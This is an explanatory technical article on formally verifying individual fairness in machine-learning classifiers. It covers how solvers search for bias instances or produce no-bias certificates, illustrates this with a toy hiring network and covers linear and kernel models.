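# Formal verification of individual fairness in machine-learning classifiers: bias instances and no-bias certificates

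## What is being checked, and the answers a verifier can give

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Fairness verification mostly deals with classifiers for tabular data, where each row describes one person and each column holds an attribute such as age, savings or weekly working hours. The output is one of two labels, such as grant or refuse a loan, or hire or reject an applicant. A learning algorithm fits the decision rule to past records, producing a formula with anywhere from a few numerical weights to many thousands. Some columns hold protected attributes, such as sex, race or age, that should not change the decision. It is hard to tell from the weights whether they do. A fairness verifier is a program that tries to prove whether protected attributes change the decision.

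A verifier checks whether a classifier can give different labels to two valid inputs that agree on every unprotected attribute and differ in a protected one. A pair with different labels is a bias instance, and a proof that no such pair exists is a no-bias certificate.

The verifier's answer depends on which inputs count as valid. A proof need not cover impossible inputs, such as an applicant who works 900 hours a week, so the user fixes an input domain, usually by setting a minimum and maximum value for each attribute. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022), a verifier for neural networks, takes these limits from the training data. For a widely used census dataset, this gives a range of 1 to 100 working hours a week.

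### Averages and pairs

Group fairness is an average-case property that compares outcomes averaged over groups. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016) defines one version, in which the probability that a program hires a minority applicant, divided by the probability that it hires anyone else, must exceed 1 − ε for some small ε. Individual fairness is a worst-case property that compares people two at a time, so a single badly treated pair is enough to violate it.

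A classifier can pass either test and fail the other. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, imagine loan software that approves a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The approval rates are equal, yet two applicants who differ only in colour can easily get different decisions. The hiring program that Albarghouthi and colleagues use as their example fails the other test. Its inputs are college rank and years of experience, not ethnicity, so changing an applicant's ethnicity cannot change its output. But in the population they assume, minority applicants come from colleges ranked five places lower on average, so the program hires roughly 9% of minority applicants and 19% of the rest.

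### Where the definition comes from

The demand that a classifier treat similar people similarly goes back to Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Their classifier M is randomised: it maps each person to a probability distribution over outcomes. A function d gives the distance between any two people for the task at hand, with 0 for people who ought to count as alike. M is fair if, for every pair x and y,

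D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two distributions are. With a yes-or-no outcome and the simplest choice of D, two applicants at distance 0.1 may have chances of a loan that differ by at most 0.1.

The verifier's answer depends on the metric d. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator or civil rights organisation would supply a metric that was public and open to revision. They conceded that justifying access to such a metric was among the most challenging parts of their framework.

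A very crude choice of d avoids the difficulty by setting the distance to 0 for two people who differ only in protected attributes and to 1 for any other two people. A distance of 1 imposes no constraint, while a distance of 0 requires a deterministic classifier to give both people the same label. The result is the attribute-flip definition, under which changing only the protected attributes must not change the label. Galhotra and colleagues came to this special case from software testing. They called violations of it causal discrimination because flipping one input and rerunning the program is a small causal experiment. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes the condition of Dwork and colleagues as a generalisation of causal discrimination, although the Dwork condition came first.

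The attribute flip compares only inputs that match on every unprotected attribute, so a man with six years' experience and a woman with five never form a pair, however differently the classifier treats them. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) allows some such pairs by giving every attribute a threshold and counting two inputs as close if they differ by no more than the threshold in each. An unlimited threshold for protected attributes and a threshold of zero for the others reproduces the attribute flip; small non-zero thresholds on unprotected attributes give what is now usually called a relaxed query. The paper also supplied the terms "individual bias instance", for an offending pair, and NO BIAS, which its verifier outputs once it has proved that no such pair exists. Other papers use "counterexample" or "discriminatory instance"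 for the pair.

The attribute flip is still the usual target. In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) define it as f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) for every combination x of unprotected values and every two settings s₁ and s₂ of the protected ones. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes this constraint as the typical formalisation.

### A hiring network small enough to check by hand

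Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, a verifier that computes bounds on a network's output, illustrate the problem with a toy neural network for hiring. It takes an interview score x₁ from 1 to 5, the applicant's sex x₂ (0 for female, 1 for male) and years of experience x₃ from 0 to 5. Sex is the protected attribute. Two intermediate units, or neurons, each form a weighted sum and pass it through ReLU, the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

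h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2x₃)

h₂ = ReLU(−0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 0.4x₃)

The output is o = 0.2h₁ − h₂, and the applicant gets the job if o > 0.

Take an interview score of 1 and three years' experience. For a woman, h₁ is 5.6 and h₂ is 1.0, so o = 1.12 − 1.0 = 0.12 and she is in. For a man, h₁ is 6.1 and h₂ is 1.7, so o = 1.22 − 1.7 = −0.48 and he is out. That is a bias instance. The domain holds 5 × 2 × 6 = 60 possible applicants, which make 30 pairs, and the same arithmetic settles all of them:

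| Interview score | 0 years | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | woman only | woman only | woman only | woman only | neither | neither |
| 2 | both | both | both | both | woman only | woman only |
| 3 | both | both | both | both | both | both |
| 4 | both | both | both | both | both | both |
| 5 | both | both | both | both | both | both |

The network gives both people the same decision in 24 pairs (22 where both get the job, 2 where neither does). The other 6 pairs are bias instances, all in the woman's favour. The bias runs in this direction because of the network's weights. Being male adds 0.1 to the output through h₁ but subtracts 0.7 through h₂ wherever h₂ is already positive. In one of the six, at score 1 with no experience, the man's output is exactly 0, and he is rejected only because the rule requires more than 0.

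The table also shows that a woman with an interview score of 1 gets the job with three years' experience but not with four. This hiring policy is absurd, but it doesn't violate individual fairness, because the two women differ in an unprotected attribute. Rejecting both applicants in a pair likewise counts as fair, whether or not either deserved the job.

The network also shows how the group and individual measures relate. Galhotra and colleagues score group discrimination as the gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates, and causal discrimination as the fraction of inputs whose label changes under some flip. Women get the job in 28 of 30 profiles and men in 22 of 30, so the group score is 0.2. The six bias instances involve 12 of the 60 applicants, so the causal score is also 0.2. The scores match because every bias instance favours women. If three of them had favoured men, the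 group score would be zero and the causal score would still be 0.2. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the group score cannot exceed the causal score, but the proof counts every combination of attributes equally. The theorem no longer applies in a real population where ethnicity and college rank are correlated, so the hiring program that never sees ethnicity can still produce unequal rates.

### Bias instance, certificate or neither

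The correct answer for the toy network over its full domain is a bias instance, and the verifier can return any of the six. The correct answer becomes "no bias" if the domain includes only interview scores of 3 and above. A certificate applies only to a specific model, set of protected attributes and input domain, and changing any of them can invalidate it.

John and colleagues hold verifiers to two standards. A verifier is sound if, whenever it outputs NO BIAS, the model has no bias instance in the domain. It is complete if it always finishes, either with a correct NO BIAS or with a pair that is a bias instance. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never outputs NO BIAS is sound. A sound verifier's usefulness therefore depends on how often it reaches an answer.

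Few verifiers are both sound and complete for interesting models in reasonable time. No complete method can exist for arbitrary programs, and John and colleagues show that the problem is already NP-hard (roughly, no known method solves every case quickly) for polynomial models of degree two. Verifiers commonly keep soundness and give up completeness. Such a verifier sometimes lacks the time or precision to find either a pair that shows bias or a proof that no such pair exists, and the result is then undecided.

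The papers use different terms for these answers, and some are easy to misread. Biswas and Rajan ask a solver to satisfy the conditions for a bias instance, so SAT means a violation, UNSAT means a certificate, and UNK means unknown. Zhang and Sun use "verified", "falsified" and "undecided", and one bias instance is enough to falsify a model. Kim and colleagues call a region (a part of the domain with narrower ranges) "falsified" only if the two inputs of every pair in it get different labels. On one of their census networks, they found 71,012 bias instances but reported 0% of the domain as falsified.

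An undecided result shows something about the verifier but hardly anything about the model. Zhang and Sun recount that when Biswas and Rajan ran Fairify on 25 networks, it falsified 19, left 6 undecided and certified none. Kim and colleagues later ran their own tool on the same 25 networks and found bias instances in all of them, including the 6 that Fairify had left undecided.

### What testing leaves open

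Testing can find a bias instance without a verifier. Galhotra and colleagues built a testing tool, Themis, that generates random inputs, flips the protected attributes and checks whether the output changes, so it doesn't need the correct decision for any input. They ran it on 20 pieces of decision software, 12 of them from research on avoiding discrimination, and in the worst case the supposedly fair software discriminated on 98% of a part of the input domain. A pair found this way is as good as one found by a solver, because anyone can confirm it by running the model twice.

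Random tests that find no bias instance do not show that none exists. Themis estimates the biased fraction p from r random tests and stops once the margin of error, z√(p(1 − p)/r), is small enough, where z depends on the confidence level the user wants. If no test has found a bias instance, the estimate and the margin are both 0 for any r, so the formula fails in the case that matters for a guarantee. The probability that every test misses gives a better bound. If a fraction q of inputs is biased, r independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)^r, so r clean tests rule out, at 95% confidence, only fractions above about 3/r.

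Random testing is enough on the toy network, where one pair in five is a bias instance and ten random pairs miss all of them about 11% of the time. It provides much weaker evidence on a large domain. One of the credit-risk networks that Kim and colleagues examined has an input domain of more than 435 trillion individuals. Even if a million tests found no bias instance, 1.3 billion of those individuals could still get a different label after a flip. Testing could prove that there are no bias instances only by trying every pair.

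### Why real domains rule out enumeration

Most of the experiments in this field train their classifiers on the same four datasets:

- Adult: UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census with 14 attributes, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
- German Credit: UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) has 1,000 people with 20 attributes each, and a label of good or bad credit risk.
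- Bank Marketing: UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bank Marketing* (2012) covers a Portuguese bank's telephone campaigns in 45,211 records with 16 attributes, and the task is to predict whether a client will take out a term deposit.
- COMPAS: the news organisation ProPublica collected the risk scores that over 7,000 arrested people in one Florida county, Broward, received in 2013 and 2014, and looked up who faced new charges within two years; classifiers trained on the data predict reoffending.

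Two of these datasets have known defects. The notes to *South German Credit* (2019), the UCI Machine Learning Repository's corrected release, report severe coding errors in the older German Credit file. They also say that an applicant's sex can't be recovered from the data, because single men and women who are not single share a code. A verifier that flips "sex" on a German Credit model is therefore changing something other than sex, though many experiments on this dataset, including those of Kim and colleagues, use age as the protected attribute. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had failed to apply its two-year cutoff to people who reoffended. Such defects affect what a model learns but don't invalidate a proof about the trained model.

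The records in each dataset cover almost none of the input domain, which is the set of all combinations of attribute values. In Adult, eight attributes have short lists of possible values: type of employer, education, marital status, occupation, family relationship, race, sex and country of origin. Multiplying the lengths of those lists gives about 31 million combinations. Flipping the sex on every record in the dataset would cover well under 1% of them. Adding weekly hours, with a hundred possible values, raises the total to about 3 billion, and age and capital gains increase it further.

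Checking all 435 trillion inputs to the German Credit network one by one would take about fourteen years at a million predictions a second. Faster hardware would shorten this, perhaps by a lot for a very small network, but each additional attribute multiplies the number of inputs, and a single real-valued attribute makes it infinite. A proof therefore has to cover whole ranges of inputs at once.

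## Turning the fairness question into a search over pairs of inputs

A verifier can cover whole ranges of inputs by treating each attribute as an unknown. It passes the unknowns to a solver, a program that either finds values that meet a list of constraints or proves that none exist. The constraints describe a bias instance, so any solution is a bias instance, and a proof that no solution exists is a no-bias certificate.

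### The list of constraints

For the toy hiring network, the unknowns are two applicants, (x₁, x₂, x₃) and (x₁′, x₂′, x₃′). The constraints are:

1. Both applicants are valid: interview scores are whole numbers from 1 to 5, sex is 0 or 1, and years of experience are whole numbers from 0 to 5.
2. The unprotected attributes match: x₁ = x₁′ and x₃ = x₃′.
3. The protected attribute differs: x₂ ≠ x₂′.
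4. Two copies of the network, with the same weights, compute an output o for the first applicant and o′ for the second.
5. The labels differ: either o > 0 and o′ ≤ 0, or o ≤ 0 and o′ > 0.

The last line negates the fairness condition, so the solver proves the network fair by showing that no pair gets unequal treatment.

If the domain includes only interview scores of 3 and above, the constraints have no solution, which can be proved with algebra. Where h₂ is zero, the output is 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.24x₃, which is always positive. Where h₂ is positive, the output is 0.6x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.16x₃, and its minimum is 0.4, for a man with a score of 3 and five years' experience. The output is positive in both cases, so everyone is hired and the labels can't differ. This proof covers all 36 applicants without running the network on any of them.

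Small choices in the constraints can change the answer. Biswas and Rajan's printed formula for Fairify requires one output to be below zero and the other above it, so it misses the toy network's bias instance at a score of 1 with no experience, where the man's output is exactly 0. The formula also requires every protected attribute to differ, while their definition of fairness requires only one to. Suppose sex and race are each coded 0 or 1, and a model grants loans only when the two codes are equal. Changing either attribute alone flips the decision, but changing both does not, so a solver that searches only for pairs that differ in both would wrongly certify the model. This problem doesn't arise when a verifier checks one protected attribute at a time. When it checks several at once, the constraint should require at least one of them to differ.

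### Replacing probabilities with signs

Many classifiers end with a function that turns a raw score y into a probability. With two classes, this is often the sigmoid, Sig(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), and the label is positive if the result exceeds 0.5. Exponentials are hard to handle for solvers that use linear arithmetic, but Sig(y) exceeds 0.5 exactly when y > 0, so the verifier can drop the sigmoid and check whether y is positive.

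In networks with one output per class, softmax divides each e^(yᵢ) by the sum of all of them, which leaves the order of the raw scores yᵢ unchanged. The predicted class is therefore the one with the largest raw score, and with two classes it depends only on the sign of y₀ − y₁. Without softmax, a ReLU network reduces to linear formulas plus an either-or choice at each neuron. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which combine logic with arithmetic, can represent this exactly.

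### The same search as a minimisation

John and colleagues write the search as an optimisation problem. If f is the model's numerical output, the task is to find

D* = the minimum of f(x) − f(x′)

over all valid x and x′ that differ in each attribute by no more than its threshold. The user also picks a tolerance δ, the largest difference in output that still counts as equal treatment. If D* is below −δ, the pair that reaches the minimum is a bias instance. Otherwise there is none. Minimising is enough to catch differences in both directions, because x and x′ can swap places.

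Ordinary optimisers can't prove that there is no bias. Gradient descent, for example, moves downhill from a starting pair and stops when small steps no longer lower the value. The value it reaches is an upper bound on D*, since a pair it never visited may give a lower one. A certificate requires a lower bound, which is a number ℓ with a proof that f(x) − f(x′) is at least ℓ for every allowed pair. If ℓ ≥ −δ, the model has no bias instance. If ℓ is below −δ and the solver has found no offending pair, the result is undecided, because the true minimum could be on either side of −δ.

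Whether a pair of inputs is a bias instance can depend on whether f is a score or a label. In the toy network, a man's output is at most 0.6 below a matching woman's. The gap is that large at an interview score of 3 with five years' experience, where her output is 1.0 and his is 0.4, and both get the job. With a tolerance of 0.5 on raw outputs, this pair is a bias instance, but if only the labels count, the network provably treats the sexes alike at that interview score.

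### Why a robustness verifier needs two copies

Many existing neural-network verifiers were built to check local robustness. The user supplies one input x₀, such as a photograph, and the tool checks whether any input within a small distance of x₀ gets a different label. The network's label for x₀ is known in advance, so running the network once on a nearby input shows whether that input is a violation.

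*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) explains that global properties, which include individual fairness, have no fixed reference input. Both inputs can vary, so finding a violation requires comparing two outputs. Running a robustness tool on every record in a dataset would check only pairs that include one of those records. Properties that compare several runs of one program are called hyperproperties. The standard way to check them is self-composition, which joins copies of the program into a larger program and checks an ordinary property of that program.

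To verify fairness, Boetius and Leue put a small network in front of the classifier that takes one person's features and produces a version for each value of the protected attribute. A separate copy of the classifier scores each version. A small network at the end then outputs a number that is non-negative exactly when some class has the top score, or ties for it, in every copy. The weights of the two added networks are set by hand, using identities such as max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, so they represent the condition exactly. Boetius and Leue prove that the classifier satisfies the fairness condition if and only if the joined network's output is non-negative for every input in a box of ranges. This is an ordinary single-input property, so a verifier can be applied to it if it accepts networks with this more complicated layout. They ran no experiments.

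This construction needs five copies of the classifier for a protected attribute with five values. A pairwise version needs only two, however many values there are. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, build one for their tool PyFair, which explores the network's possible paths one at a time. Their dual network takes the input (p, n, p′), where n holds the unprotected attributes and p and p′ are two settings of the protected ones. Split the first layer's weight matrix into columns W_P for protected attributes and W_N for unprotected ones. The dual network's first layer is then

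```
[ W_P   W_N    0  ]
[  0    W_N   W_P ]
```

and each later layer, with weights W, becomes

```
[ W   0 ]
[ 0   W ]
```

The zeros keep the two copies from mixing. Each layer's constant terms appear twice, once per copy. For the toy network, with inputs in the order x₂, x₁, x₃, x₂′, the first layer is

```
[ 0.5   2.0   1.2    0  ]
[ 0.7  −0.2   0.4    0  ]
[  0    2.0   1.2   0.5 ]
[  0   −0.2   0.4   0.7 ]
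```

The top two rows compute h₁ and h₂ for one applicant, and the bottom two compute them for the other. A final node outputs 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. Because the two copies share the unprotected attributes n, the combined network for a model with 14 attributes, one of them protected, needs 15 inputs instead of 28.

Huang and colleagues prove that the classifier has a bias instance if and only if the dual network outputs 1 for some (p, n, p′) with p ≠ p′ and both (p, n) and (p′, n) valid. The proof follows from the definitions, since a bias instance supplies the three parts of such an input, and any such input splits back into a bias instance. If the tool covers every case and the output is always 0, the theorem certifies that the classifier has no bias instance. This holds only if the constraints represent the classifier and the domain exactly.

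Both inputs in a pair must be valid, which limits what a certificate covers. If the domain excludes husbands recorded as female, flipping a husband's sex gives an invalid input. He then belongs to no pair, so the check doesn't constrain how a model treats him.

### Whole numbers and categories

By default, a solver treats every attribute as a real number, so the domain constraints have to specify which values are possible. Classifiers often receive categorical attributes in one-hot form, with a separate 0-or-1 column for each category. Without a constraint that exactly one column is 1, the solver may return an applicant who is both single and married. The constraints must also account for rescaling. If a network receives ages 18 to 90 rescaled to the range 0 to 1, whole-number ages become multiples of 1/72.

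Whole-number constraints slow the search. John and colleagues let the user keep them for attributes with few values, by solving a separate problem for each combination of values, and drop them for attributes such as age. Dropping them is safe for certificates, because a proof that covers every fractional age also covers the whole ones. The proof for the toy network, for instance, also holds for fractional interview scores. But dropping them can produce spurious pairs. If a model treats men and women differently only between the ages of 40.2 and 40.8, the solver may return a pair of people aged 40.5. The verifier then has to reject that pair and keep searching, possibly forever, so it is no longer complete.

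*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids fractions. Its networks replace weighted sums with two-input logic gates, and every input is a string of bits. The paper sorts each numerical attribute into at most 20 buckets and codes the bucket as a run of ones followed by zeros, so 11100 is valid but 10100 isn't. A solver that handles only true-or-false variables can then check the whole problem. Bucketing loses precision, because the model treats different values in the same bucket as identical.

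### How hard the search is

The solver may have to consider both branches of every ReLU neuron. A network with n neurons therefore has up to 2^n combinations of branches, and two copies have up to 2^(2n), which is about 10^60 for n = 100. When Biswas and Rajan gave the plain two-copy formula to a standard SMT solver with a 30-hour limit, it settled only one of their 25 networks.

These are worst-case counts, and many of the combinations can't occur for any valid input. In the toy network, for example, h₁ is positive for every applicant, so only h₂ needs splitting. Boetius and Leue suggest that trained networks generally use far fewer combinations than they could, and that this may be why checking all pairs has become feasible. But the problem is NP-hard, so no encoding removes the worst case.

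### Targeted and relaxed queries

A targeted query restricts the search to a subpopulation by changing only the domain limits. Biswas and Rajan give the example of loan applicants who have at least a high-school education, work more than 50 hours a week and have jobs in sales. Checking the toy network for scores of 3 and above is also a targeted query. The user can exclude impossible people by adding constraints that link attributes, for example that nobody has more years of work experience than years of age.

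A relaxed query, which lets unprotected attributes differ by up to a tolerance ε, includes more pairs than the ordinary query. Every ordinary bias instance also solves the relaxed query, so a no-bias certificate for the relaxed query also covers the ordinary one.

The trouble is that a relaxed query on hard labels also fails classifiers that take no account of the protected attribute. Let u and v be two values of the relaxed attribute no more than ε apart, with all other unprotected attributes held fixed. Suppose the label changes between them for people with protected value p, so that f(u, p) ≠ f(v, p). Now take any other protected value p′ for which (u, p′) is valid. The label f(u, p′) can't equal two different labels, so it differs from at least one of them:

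- If it differs from f(u, p), then (u, p) and (u, p′) form an ordinary bias instance.
- If it differs from f(v, p), then (v, p) and (u, p′) form a relaxed one, since they differ in the protected attribute and by at most ε in the relaxed attribute.

Suppose the toy employer ignored sex and applied the network's rule for women to everyone. At an interview score of 1, that rule accepts applicants with three years' experience but rejects those with four. With a tolerance of one year, a woman with three years and a man with four would then count as a bias instance, even though sex plays no part in the decision.

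If an attribute varies continuously and the label depends on it at all, some values that are arbitrarily close together get different labels, so the classifier fails for every ε above zero. For whole-number attributes, a tolerance of 1 has the same effect. If every unprotected attribute is relaxed in this way, only a classifier that gives everyone the same label can pass. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) note in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* that only "degenerate" networks satisfy such properties without some allowance near decision boundaries, and Boetius and Leue make the same point about global robustness.

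A relaxed bias instance is therefore weak evidence of bias without a further check. For a pair (u, p) and (v, p′) with different labels, running the model on (u, p′) and (v, p) is enough. If changing only the protected attribute makes no difference at u or at v, the pair shows only that the label changes somewhere between u and v. Biswas and Rajan found more violations with relaxed queries than with ordinary ones and attributed the increase to the stricter requirement, but models that ignored race entirely could show the same increase. Relaxed certificates remain meaningful, but mostly for regions where the relaxed attributes don't affect the label.

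### Confidence gates

Athavale and colleagues avoid the problem by ignoring disagreements in which neither prediction is confident. They define confidence as the largest softmax probability and choose a threshold κ. The network is fair if, whenever it classifies an input x with confidence above κ, it gives the same label to every similar x′ that differs in the protected attribute.

This lets the label change only where confidence is low. Suppose a two-class model ignores the protected attribute, and its raw score changes by at most s between inputs within the tolerance. If two such inputs fall on opposite sides of zero, both scores are within s of zero, so both confidences are at most Sig(s). The model therefore passes whenever Sig(s) ≤ κ. For κ = 0.9, s can be as large as about 2.2.

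However, the gate also hides real bias among borderline cases. Across the toy network's six bias instances, the most confident prediction has an output of 0.56, which a sigmoid would convert to a confidence of about 0.64. With κ = 0.65, the network would therefore be certified fair, even though one pair in five gets different decisions because of sex. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network passes trivially if it is never confident. Kresse and colleagues use the same kind of gate, but they guard against this by checking that confidence exceeds the threshold for at least one input.

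Checking a confidence threshold requires the probabilities, so the verifier can no longer drop the softmax. Athavale and colleagues approximate it with straight-line pieces and add this approximation to two joined copies of the network in Marabou, an existing verifier. The error is negligible with two classes but can reach 0.17 with three, so certifying a three-class network at κ may require a proof at κ − 0.17. They proved their German Credit network fair at a threshold of 0.5, for sex and for age separately, in about ten seconds each. Two-class confidence never falls below 0.5, so this threshold excludes almost nobody. They report that their three-class COMPAS network is fair for ethnicity above a confidence of 0.999 and unfair below 0.969, with the range in between undecided, so the guarantee covers only near-certain predictions.

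### Score tolerances and learned metrics

Another way to avoid the problem is to compare probabilities instead of labels. In *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, Benussi, Patane and colleagues look for the largest difference in output between any two similar people and call the network fair if it is at most δ. A small step across the decision boundary changes the probability only slightly, so it no longer counts as a violation. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so the model that ignores the protected attribute passes whenever s/4 ≤ δ. But the certificate no longer guarantees equal decisions. With δ = 0.1, a network can pass even if it rejects an applicant whose probability is 0.47 and accepts a similar applicant whose probability is 0.55.

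Here too the sigmoid has to stay in the encoding, because equal steps in the raw score don't produce equal steps in probability. Increasing the score from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while increasing it from 4 to 5 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.993. Benussi and colleagues therefore bound the curve above and below with straight lines.

They also replace separate tolerances for each attribute with a similarity metric learned from data. The simplest is a weighted distance with weights of zero on protected attributes, so that differences in those attributes cost nothing. A Mahalanobis distance,

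d(x′, x″) = √((x′ − x″)ᵀ S (x′ − x″)),

uses a matrix S to take account of correlations between attributes. If sex and occupation are linked in the data, a woman and a man in different occupations can count as similar, a comparison that the attribute flip never makes. A third option measures distance after another neural network has transformed both inputs. This is more flexible, but it makes it harder to say why two people count as similar.

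The pairs within a Mahalanobis distance of ε form an ellipsoid, which linear constraints can't describe exactly. Benussi and colleagues rotate the axes to line up with the ellipsoid and enclose it in a box. If λᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue of S, the two inputs may differ along axis i by at most ε/√λᵢ. The box contains every similar pair, so a proof over the box holds for the metric. However, the solver may find a pair near a corner of the box that lies outside the ellipsoid and so isn't a bias instance under the metric.

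## Linear, kernel and tree models

For some kinds of classifier, a verifier can determine exactly or almost exactly whether the model is individually fair. The simplest is a linear classifier, which multiplies each attribute by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and accepts anyone whose total is above zero. Checking a single inequality shows whether such a model has a bias instance.

### When a linear model is biased

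Let p be a protected attribute coded 0 or 1, with weight a, and let s be the rest of the score. The total score is s + a·p. If the unprotected attributes vary continuously, s takes every value from a minimum L to a maximum U.

Suppose a is positive. Changing p from 0 to 1 then changes the decision exactly when s ≤ 0 and s + a > 0, so a bias instance exists if and only if some reachable s satisfies

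−a < s ≤ 0.

The range from L to U contains such a value exactly when L ≤ 0 and U > −a. If a is negative, the same argument works with the codes 0 and 1 swapped.

An employer might score applicants by x − 3.5 + 0.4p, with a cutoff of 0, where x is years of experience from 0 to 10 and p is a protected attribute equal to 0 or 1. The score without the protected term, s = x − 3.5, runs from −3.5 to 6.5. The decision depends on p for applicants with s between −0.4 and 0, who have between 3.1 and 3.5 years' experience. For example, someone with 3.3 years scores −0.2 if p = 0 and 0.2 if p = 1.

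When a is positive, a linear model has no bias instance only if L > 0, in which case it accepts everyone, or U ≤ −a, in which case it rejects everyone. A linear model that gives the protected attribute any weight can therefore have a no-bias certificate only on a domain where everyone gets the same label.

A similar argument applies to every classifier. For each value of the protected attribute, a decision boundary separates the unprotected profiles the classifier accepts from those it rejects. The classifier has no bias instance only if it accepts the same profiles for every group, so with continuous attributes the groups' boundaries must coincide throughout the domain. If two boundaries differ even slightly, the profiles between them get a label that depends on the person's group.

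When attributes take only whole-number values, a model with a nonzero a can still be fair, because the strip may contain no valid input. If the employer counts experience in whole years, s is −0.5 at three years and 0.5 at four. No applicant falls between −0.4 and 0, so the model is fair. It would stay fair for any a up to 0.5, but at a = 0.6 it would fail for applicants with three years. The range of a that keeps the model fair shrinks quickly as attributes are added. If a professional certificate is worth 0.3 points, an applicant with three years and a certificate has s = −0.2, and the model is biased again. With whole-number attributes, comparing L with U is also no longer enough. The verifier must check whether any combination of whole numbers puts s in the strip. This includes the subset-sum problem (whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total), which is NP-hard.

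### One procedure, three solvers

John and colleagues built verifiers for linear models and two kinds of kernel model, all of which share the same outer procedure. For each allowed combination of values of a few discrete attributes, such as sex, a solver computes a lower bound on the score difference f(x) − f(x′). The verifier certifies the model only if every bound is high enough. The solver's method depends on the type of model.

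**Linear models.** If the model predicts a number, the score difference is linear and can be minimised exactly with mixed-integer linear programming, a standard way to optimise linear formulas in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For classifiers, John and colleagues instead minimise the product g(x)·g(x′), where g is the raw score, because it is negative when the two scores have opposite signs.

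The quadratic part of this product is indefinite, not positive semidefinite as they state. With weights w, it is (w·x)(w·x′), which is positive when x = x′ = w and negative when x = w and x′ = −w. It is therefore shaped like a saddle rather than an easily minimised bowl, and a solver that assumed a bowl could stop at the wrong point. The mistake may not have affected their experiments, which compare people who differ only in protected attributes. Once the solver fixes p = 0 for one person and p = 1 for the other, the product is s(s + a), which is bowl-shaped.

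A simpler formulation avoids the product by maximising g(x) subject to g(x′) ≤ 0 and the usual constraints on the pair, all of which are linear. A bias instance exists exactly when the maximum is above zero. For the employer's model, the maximum is 0.4 if experience is continuous and −0.1 if it is measured in whole years, which matches the results above.

**Polynomial kernels.** A kernel classifier scores people by comparing them with selected training examples, called support vectors. Each one pushes the score up or down depending on its own label. With a polynomial kernel the score is a polynomial in the attributes, and John and colleagues bound it using sums of squares. The idea is easiest to see with one variable:

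t² − 4t + 7 = (t − 2)² + 3.

A square can't be negative, so rewriting the expression this way proves that it is never below 3. For a classifier, the solver looks for the largest ℓ such that f(x) − f(x′) − ℓ can be written as a sum of squares, plus other sums of squares multiplied by expressions that are non-negative on the domain (such as x₁ − 1, if x₁ is at least 1). Higher-degree polynomials bring ℓ closer to the true minimum, but nobody knows in advance what degree is enough, so the method is sound but incomplete. It also scales badly, taking about ten seconds on models with 8 attributes and well over an hour on models with 20.

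With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a support vector xᵢ with weight wᵢ contributes wᵢ·exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) to the score of a person x, and this contribution shrinks with distance. A person can therefore have a clearly positive or clearly negative score only near a support vector with the matching label, so the algorithm takes each pair of support vectors with opposite labels and searches near them.

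The score difference is hard to minimise even there, so the algorithm instead minimises a weighted sum of squared distances to the support vectors. According to the pseudocode in the paper's supplement, it then computes the actual score difference at the pair that minimises this sum. If it finds no bias instance, it reports the smallest recorded difference as a lower bound.

But the score difference at one pair is not a lower bound for all pairs, because the difference at another pair may be smaller. A small example shows that this can produce a false certificate. Let q be an applicant's savings, scaled so that the average is 0, and let p be the protected attribute. Take γ = 1 and four support vectors of equal weight: (q, p) = (1, 0) and (−1, 1) are positive, and (−1, 0) and (1, 1) are negative. This model accepts people with p = 0 if their savings are above average and people with p = 1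 if their savings are below average. Two people with the same savings but different values of p therefore get opposite labels unless q = 0. Yet the sum of squared distances is smallest at q = 0, where both scores are 0. The algorithm checks only this point, finds a difference of 0 and outputs NO BIAS.

A "no bias" verdict from this algorithm is therefore not a proof. The bias instances it finds are still valid, because it checks their scores directly.

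### What the verifiers found

John and colleagues tested 24 models on four datasets: German Credit, a version of Adult cut down to eight attributes, a fraud detection dataset and a consumer credit dataset. They trained each type of model once with the protected attributes and once with those attributes set to zero throughout the training data.

| Model | German Credit | Adult | Fraud | Consumer credit |
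|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | bias | bias | bias | bias |
| Linear, masked | no bias | no bias | no bias | no bias |
| Polynomial | no bias | possible | possible | no bias |
| Polynomial, masked | no bias | possible | possible | no bias |
| RBF | bias | bias | bias | bias |
| RBF, masked | no bias | bias | bias | no bias |

The linear results agree with the inequality. Training with the attribute gives it some weight, and masking it removes that weight. The bias instance that the verifier found for the linear Adult model is a married 60-year-old man with a bachelor's degree who works eight hours a week in a professional job. The model predicts an income of at least $50,000 if he is white and less if his race is "Other".

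"Possible" means that the verifier found neither a proof nor a bias instance. The masked polynomial models with this verdict are in fact fair, because every support vector has a zero in the protected position and so the protected attribute does not affect the score. The "no bias" verdicts on unmasked polynomial models are more surprising, since a model trained with the protected attribute would normally give it some influence, and even a slight influence usually separates the decision boundaries for different values of the attribute. The solver's small numerical error may have hidden a weak effect.

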